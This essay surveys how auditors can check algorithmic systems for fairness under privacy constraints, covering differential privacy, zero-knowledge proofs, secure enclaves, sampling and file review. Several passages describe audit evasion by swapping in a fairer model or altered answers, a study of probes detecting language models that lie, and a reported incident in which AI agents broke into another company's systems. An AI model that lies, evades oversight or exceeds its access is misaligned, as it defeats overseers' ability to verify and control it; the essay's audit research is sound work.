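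An auditor can check for noise by submitting the same query twice. If the organisation adds fresh noise each time, the two answers should differ slightly. With Laplace noise of scale 10, they will be within about 41 of each other 95% of the time. Identical answers may be legitimate, because some systems, such as LinkedIn's in 2018, deliberately reuse the same noise. Each repeat with fresh noise uses up some of the privacy budget, so the auditor should save this check for the most important figures. It won't detect records that the organisation deleted before the first query.

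### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

Even complete records don't help if they come from a model other than the one used on customers. A company could submit a fair model for audit and use an unfair one in practice, or change its answers when it recognises an auditor. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If the lender answers every audit query about a woman with the model's decision on a similar man, the auditor will find no gap in approval rates.

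In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect this kind of swap. They trained 1,500 small models, then trained a detector to judge whether a reported answer came from the query or from a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive, and the calculations closest to the input helped most. An auditor who has only totals cannot examine those calculations or anything comparable.

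Some proposals for protecting privacy would make such cheating easier. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' scheme, the auditor tells the platform which group to study and how many records to supply. The platform applies its model to its own data, then releases a noisy or synthetic version that preserves the relationship between group, outcome and prediction. Using the platform's data avoids testing the model on the wrong population. But the auditor never queries the model, so a dishonest platform could produce the entire dataset with a fairer model than the one it actually uses.

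If the public can use the system, the auditor can compare the answers people receive with the audited model's answers. If the two models differ on 1% of inputs, 300 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one difference. This works for a credit-scoring model that always gives the same score for the same input. A chatbot can answer the same input differently each time, so the auditor would have to compare how often each kind of answer occurs, which takes many more queries.

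### What zero-knowledge proofs certify

Cryptography can provide stronger evidence that a company used a particular model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In an audit, it could work like this:

1. Before the audit, the company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from its model and records. Nobody can work out the data from the code, and the company can't later substitute other data that fits it.

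2. The auditor specifies a calculation, such as a confusion matrix for each group.

3. The company runs the calculation and produces a proof that the result came from the committed model and records.

4. The auditor checks the proof, which a false result would have only a negligible chance of passing.

If the company also proves that its answers to customers come from the committed model, it can't use one model for the audit and another to serve customers. Producing such proofs takes far more computation than running the model, so they are more practical for a small credit model than for a large chatbot.

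Proofs could also certify that a company added the right noise, a use that Imana and colleagues recommend for future settlements. But *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a proof shows only that the program matches its description. If the description contains a mistake, the proof will still be valid but the privacy guarantee will be false.

Mistakes in differential privacy software are common. Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations. They ran each program on two datasets that differed by one person, kept the random numbers the same, and looked for differences that the program hadn't accounted for. In some cases, a program's estimate of how much one person could change a result was too low, so it added too little noise to protect that person.

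### What secure enclaves certify

A secure enclave offers similar assurance through hardware. It is an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. It runs code on hidden data and issues a signed certificate that identifies the code. An enclave is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break in.

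Beers and Toner describe a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute wanted to test a model on biology questions without showing them to Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights from the institute. They put the questions and the weights into an enclave, which ran only code that both sides had approved and produced certificates to prove it. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours.

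In place of a secret model and secret questions, the trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and questions from a public dataset. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to require significant engineering work. They also leave it to future versions to stop a company from deleting a model's logs or replacing the audited model with another.

Neither technology can show that the input data was complete. If Meta had calculated its coverage in an enclave, the certificate would have confirmed that the right code ran on the table it received, but the 30,063 ads would still have been missing. A zero-knowledge proof has the same weakness, because a company can commit to an incomplete set of records. Facebook could likewise have proved that every count in its link data was correct for half of its American users.

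An auditor could detect deleted records only if the company committed to its records as it created them. A lender could publish a commitment to its log every evening and give each applicant a receipt for their entry. The auditor could then collect receipts from applicants and ask the lender to prove that each entry is still in the log and included in the totals. If the lender had removed 1% of entries at random, checking 300 receipts would have a 95% chance of exposing it. This check would miss applicants who never got a receipt, so the auditor should also submit some test applications and confirm that each one gets a receipt.

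## When an auditor has to see records

An auditor who had only a lender's totals couldn't tell a rejected applicant why the lender turned them down, even if the lender could prove that the totals included every application. Totals also show little about what happened to a few people or about mistakes in the data.

### Single cases and rare harms

Differential privacy is designed to prevent released results from reliably answering questions about one person. Suppose an auditor uses such results to try to work out whether a welfare agency's system flagged a particular claimant. Assume ε covers any change to one person's record, and the auditor's method has a 5% chance of answering "flagged" if the system didn't flag the claimant. If the system did flag them, the method's chance of answering "flagged" is at most 5% × $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 13.6% at ε = 1 and 5.5% at ε = 0.1. This limit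 applies to anything the auditor calculates from the results.

Very rare harms are hard to see for the same reason. Imagine that three patients in the invented hospital died after the software failed to flag them. At ε = 0.1, a cell with a true count of zero will show three or more 37% of the time, so the deaths would go unnoticed. At ε = 1 the figure is only 2.5%, and three deaths would stand out in a cell the auditor had chosen beforehand. But in a table of 600 cells, about 15 empty ones would show three or more by chance. Even with an exact count, somebody would have to read the three files to judge whether a warning would have made any difference.

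### Small subgroups

A table that breaks down 30,000 records by two sexes, five ethnic groups, six age bands and ten regions has 600 cells, with an average of 50 people in each. If the system selects 20% of people, the 95% interval for a cell of 50 is about ±11 points before the organisation adds any noise. Noise at ε = 1 barely changes that, but at ε = 0.1 the interval grows to about ±47 points. Some cells will also hold far fewer than 50 people. An ethnic group that makes up 2% of the records has 600 people spread over 120 cells, an average of five in each.

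Access to records only partly solves the problem of small subgroups. It removes the noise and reveals suppressed cells, but the estimate still rests on the same 50 people and is still uncertain by ±11 points. To reduce that uncertainty, the auditor needs more people, perhaps from earlier years, or fewer categories. Records also let the auditor try different age bands or merge regions after a first look, without using part of a privacy budget on each attempt. When a cell holds only five people, reading their files may be more informative than calculating a rate.

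### Mistakes in the data

In *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023), Sarathy, Song and colleagues watched 19 researchers and data curators use DP Creator, a prototype tool for releasing statistics with differential privacy. Ten of them acted as analysts who had no access to the raw data. The analysts struggled to clean the data, deal with missing values and check their assumptions. One said they would normally tabulate a column first to make sure that missing values had the right code.

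The tool also asked users to set a range for each numerical variable without consulting the data, such as 0 to 110 for age. A wider range requires more noise because one person's value can change the result more. One participant chose a wide range for income, believing this would hide sensitive values, but it only made the statistic less accurate.

Such a range can conceal an error. Suppose 5% of the ages in a dataset are missing and stored as 999, and the rest average 40. The plain average would be 88, which is obviously too high. A tool that lowers every value above 110 to 110 gives 43.5, which looks plausible. An auditor who suspected this error could find it with one noisy count of the people whose recorded age is 110 or more. Someone scrolling through the rows would notice the 999s without having suspected anything.

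The participants were all new to differential privacy, so practised analysts might cope better. But practice doesn't help with a label that is wrong but plausible. If the hospital transfers a patient who then deteriorates elsewhere, its database may list the patient as not having deteriorated. An auditor would find this by reading the patient's notes or asking staff how they fill in the column.

An auditor who reads individual records can still fail to notice that others are missing. The researchers who received data on only half of Facebook's American users could have studied every row without finding anything odd.

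### Comparing similar people

Auditors may also need to know whether an organisation treated two similar people alike. Remote execution can partly test this. Code on a lender's server could pair applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit scores, then return only the share of pairs in which the lender approved one person and refused the other. But someone has to read the individual records to judge whether a particular difference was fair.

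American bank examiners do this in a comparative file review. *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing*, a guide by the software vendor Rata Associates, summarises the official procedure. Examiners select files from two groups for one type of decision and pair applicants who are alike on the factors the lender actually used. They compare the decisions and terms, and record whether a legitimate factor explains each difference. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, lets examiners review fewer files where the lender's own safeguards cover the transactions.

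Files matter partly because staff can change data before it is summarised in a table. Suppose two loan applicants' credit reports wrongly list a repaid debt as unpaid. The loan officer asks one applicant about it, corrects the entry and approves the loan, but refuses the other without asking. The lender's data then shows an unpaid debt only for the second applicant, so the two decisions look consistent. The officer's unequal help is recorded only in the file notes, if at all.

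An investigation can require both aggregate results and individual cases. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) dealt with claims that the bank that made the card's credit decisions discriminated against women. According to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*, the regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had comparable outcomes. That finding didn't explain any individual complainant's result, so the regulator also made the bank explain its decision on each complainant.

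To explain a decision about one person, an auditor needs that person's record and the model or rules the organisation applied to it. The person can often request the record. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to it, although *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, notes that weak enforcement makes such access hard to get. The record alone may not be enough, as the Dutch parents found when their childcare files didn't show why the tax office had started checking them.

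### Model internals are a different kind of access

Debates about auditors' access are often about the inside of the model rather than the records. In the study that includes their detector for swapped answers, Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits to find out which resources an auditor needs most, but none of the resources they considered was access to real people's records. They define "access" as how much of the model's internal calculations the auditor can see, "data" as the number of queries or transcripts, and "compute" as the size of the probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's work.

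| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
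| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Seeing the internals | Seeing one internal layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained it on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and tested it on 253 others. For all but the smaller probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while seeing the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs already contain the necessary information because the gap is the difference between two of their averages.

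In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that the model had classified the other way. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. The model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further gain.

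In the third, the probe had to detect when a language model was lying about whether a statement was true. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, the average AUC was 0.90. With one internal layer, it was 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. But the probes had learned about one type of lie. With full access and the most data, their average AUC was 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on others. Extra transcripts made the results slightly worse for most of the other types.

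A real auditor wouldn't have a thousand similar models with known answers to learn from, and some of the study's charts show the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes usually perform. Still, the difference between the fairness and manipulation tasks is large and has a sensible explanation.

The fairness result indirectly supports using aggregates. If an auditor sends 50 queries per group and the model approves about half of them, the measured gap will typically be off by 10 points. A table of 10,000 real decisions, 5,000 per group, is typically off by 1 point, and it describes people who actually applied. The manipulation result does not justify demanding records, because a record with a false answer looks just like one with a true answer.

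### The argument over deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against limited access. Most of that case concerns auditors who can only query a model, but several points also apply to auditors who can only request totals. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so auditors test the ones they consider relevant and miss unusual failures. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. People find some problems only by examining the data, as when researchers found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

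Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public or regulators false confidence. Audits based on aggregates carry this risk because a company could permit a single comparison that it expects to pass, then advertise the result as evidence that the whole system is sound. Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit disclose what access the auditor had, which is easy to do and would help readers spot such a case.

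Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is a partial reply. (Cen later worked on the Goyal study.) They consider query access to a model the minimum for an informative audit, but see an advantage in avoiding some of the risks of deeper access. When auditors can see individual records, much of the risk falls on the people described in them, who never agreed to an audit.

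Casper and colleagues answer that other industries already manage such risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* points out that IT auditors get full access even though their clients also have trade secrets. These precedents are more convincing about trade secrets than about privacy, because a company can claim damages for a leaked secret, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again. Still, privacy can't be an absolute bar, since bank examiners routinely read individual loan files.

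Feasibility is another objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for deeper access through secure environments for audits that must provide more assurance, but notes that tests of secure enclaves have so far covered only small systems that weren't in use. Beers and Toner are more optimistic and report that OpenMined is developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. The audited company then wouldn't learn what the researchers suspect, but it would find it harder to check that their code doesn't leak someone's record.

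Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, sensibly propose that organisations publish aggregate statistics as a minimum. Auditors who need to find out why a disparity exists would get remote analysis or controlled access to real records.

### Steps between a table and the full records

An auditor who finds a disparity can increase access gradually. In the hospital, the software missed 54 of the 120 group B patients who deteriorated, and the auditor wants to know why.

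**Finer queries** come first, because they don't require anyone else to see a record. The auditor might learn that 30 of the 54 patients were on one ward, and then that half the patients on that ward have no blood pressure reading. But to ask about blood pressure, the auditor has to know that the hospital records it.

**Synthetic data** is the next option. The scheme from Garcia Bourrée and colleagues in which a platform labels its own data and releases a randomised or artificial version is called P2NIA, and the researchers tried three privacy methods for it. With randomised response, each entry in a column with k possible values keeps its true value with probability

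$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}$$

and otherwise changes to another value at random. The auditor knows this probability and can correct for it on average. The other two methods, MST and AIM, count how often combinations of values occur, add noise to the counts, and generate artificial people who fit them. MST takes a rough look at the data before it decides which combinations to measure precisely, while AIM chooses them in rounds.

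They tested the scheme on models that predict whether an American earns more than $50,000, using two census datasets of 32,561 and 378,816 people. At ε = 10, all three methods (P2NIA, MST and AIM) came close to the true gap between men and women, even with modest samples. For comparison, a simulated auditor queried the model with invented people, and its estimates settled on the wrong value. P2NIA's estimates became less accurate at lower ε, and those from MST and AIM were unstable at intermediate ε on the larger dataset.

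These results are less impressive than they look. At ε = 10, randomised response changes only about 1 in 22,000 entries in a yes-or-no column, so the platform hands over almost the real records. The rival auditor was weak because it picked each attribute independently, with every value equally likely, so an 85-year-old was as likely to appear as a 35-year-old. MST and AIM got the gap right because they were set to preserve the relationship between group, outcome and prediction. A platform that knows which relationship matters could directly release a table of those three variables, with noise added.

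Zaccour and colleagues tested generators without such an instruction, and the synthetic data hid disparities. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports a better result for a different use. It combined separate datasets that shared some variables, generated artificial people from them and ran models on those people. The resulting fairness measures closely matched those from real data. This method could help an auditor who can query a model but has no test cases, provided the separate datasets represent the right population. An auditor looking for unexpected patterns can at best use synthetic data to find ideas to check against the real records.

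*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), a paper on artificial health records, warns that an average privacy score can hide high risks for a few patients. It recommends checking what the generator has memorised about each patient.

**A small redacted sample** shows the auditor real rows without names or other identifying details. If 2% of rows contain a certain mistake, 150 random rows have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample is poor at showing how common the mistake is, because if three of the 150 rows have it, the true share could be from 0.4% to 5.7%. The auditor should therefore use the sample to find out what is wrong, then request a count over all the records. The auditor should also choose the row numbers, or the organisation could supply the rows with the fewest mistakes. Redaction may remove the notes that explain a case, and the people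 in the sample have no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

With **supervised reading on site**, the auditor can read full files, but anything they take away is checked first. At the hospital, the auditor could compare the files of the 54 patients the software missed with those of 54 it caught. Without the second set, they might blame the misses on missing blood pressure readings, even if those were just as common among the patients the software caught.

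The terms of such a visit matter as much as being allowed in. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

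### Which access answers which question

The table gives the least access that can answer each question, assuming that the organisation reports honestly.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system select one large group more often, or make more mistakes about it? | A noisy table of counts for each group | Doesn't explain the gap |
| Is a small subgroup worse off? | Counts with little noise, pooled over several years | Records don't make the subgroup any larger |
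| Would a different input change the decision? | Model queries in pairs | Doesn't show who actually applied |
| Why does a gap exist? | Finer queries and documentation, then remote execution | The auditor must guess which columns matter |
| Is there a pattern that nobody has suspected? | Remote execution of a search over all records | Needs confirmation on fresh data |
| Are fields miscoded or labels wrong? | A random redacted sample, then a count over all records | Doesn't reveal missing rows |
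| Did the system contribute to a very rare harm? | The full files of the suspected cases, read on site | Someone has to find the cases first, for example through complaints |
| How often did similar people get different decisions? | Remote execution that pairs people and returns a count | Matches only on recorded factors |
| Was a particular difference between two people fair? | Both people's files, read on site | Staff may not have written down their reasons |
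| Why did the organisation refuse this person? | That person's record, and the model or rules applied to it | Says nothing about how it treats others |
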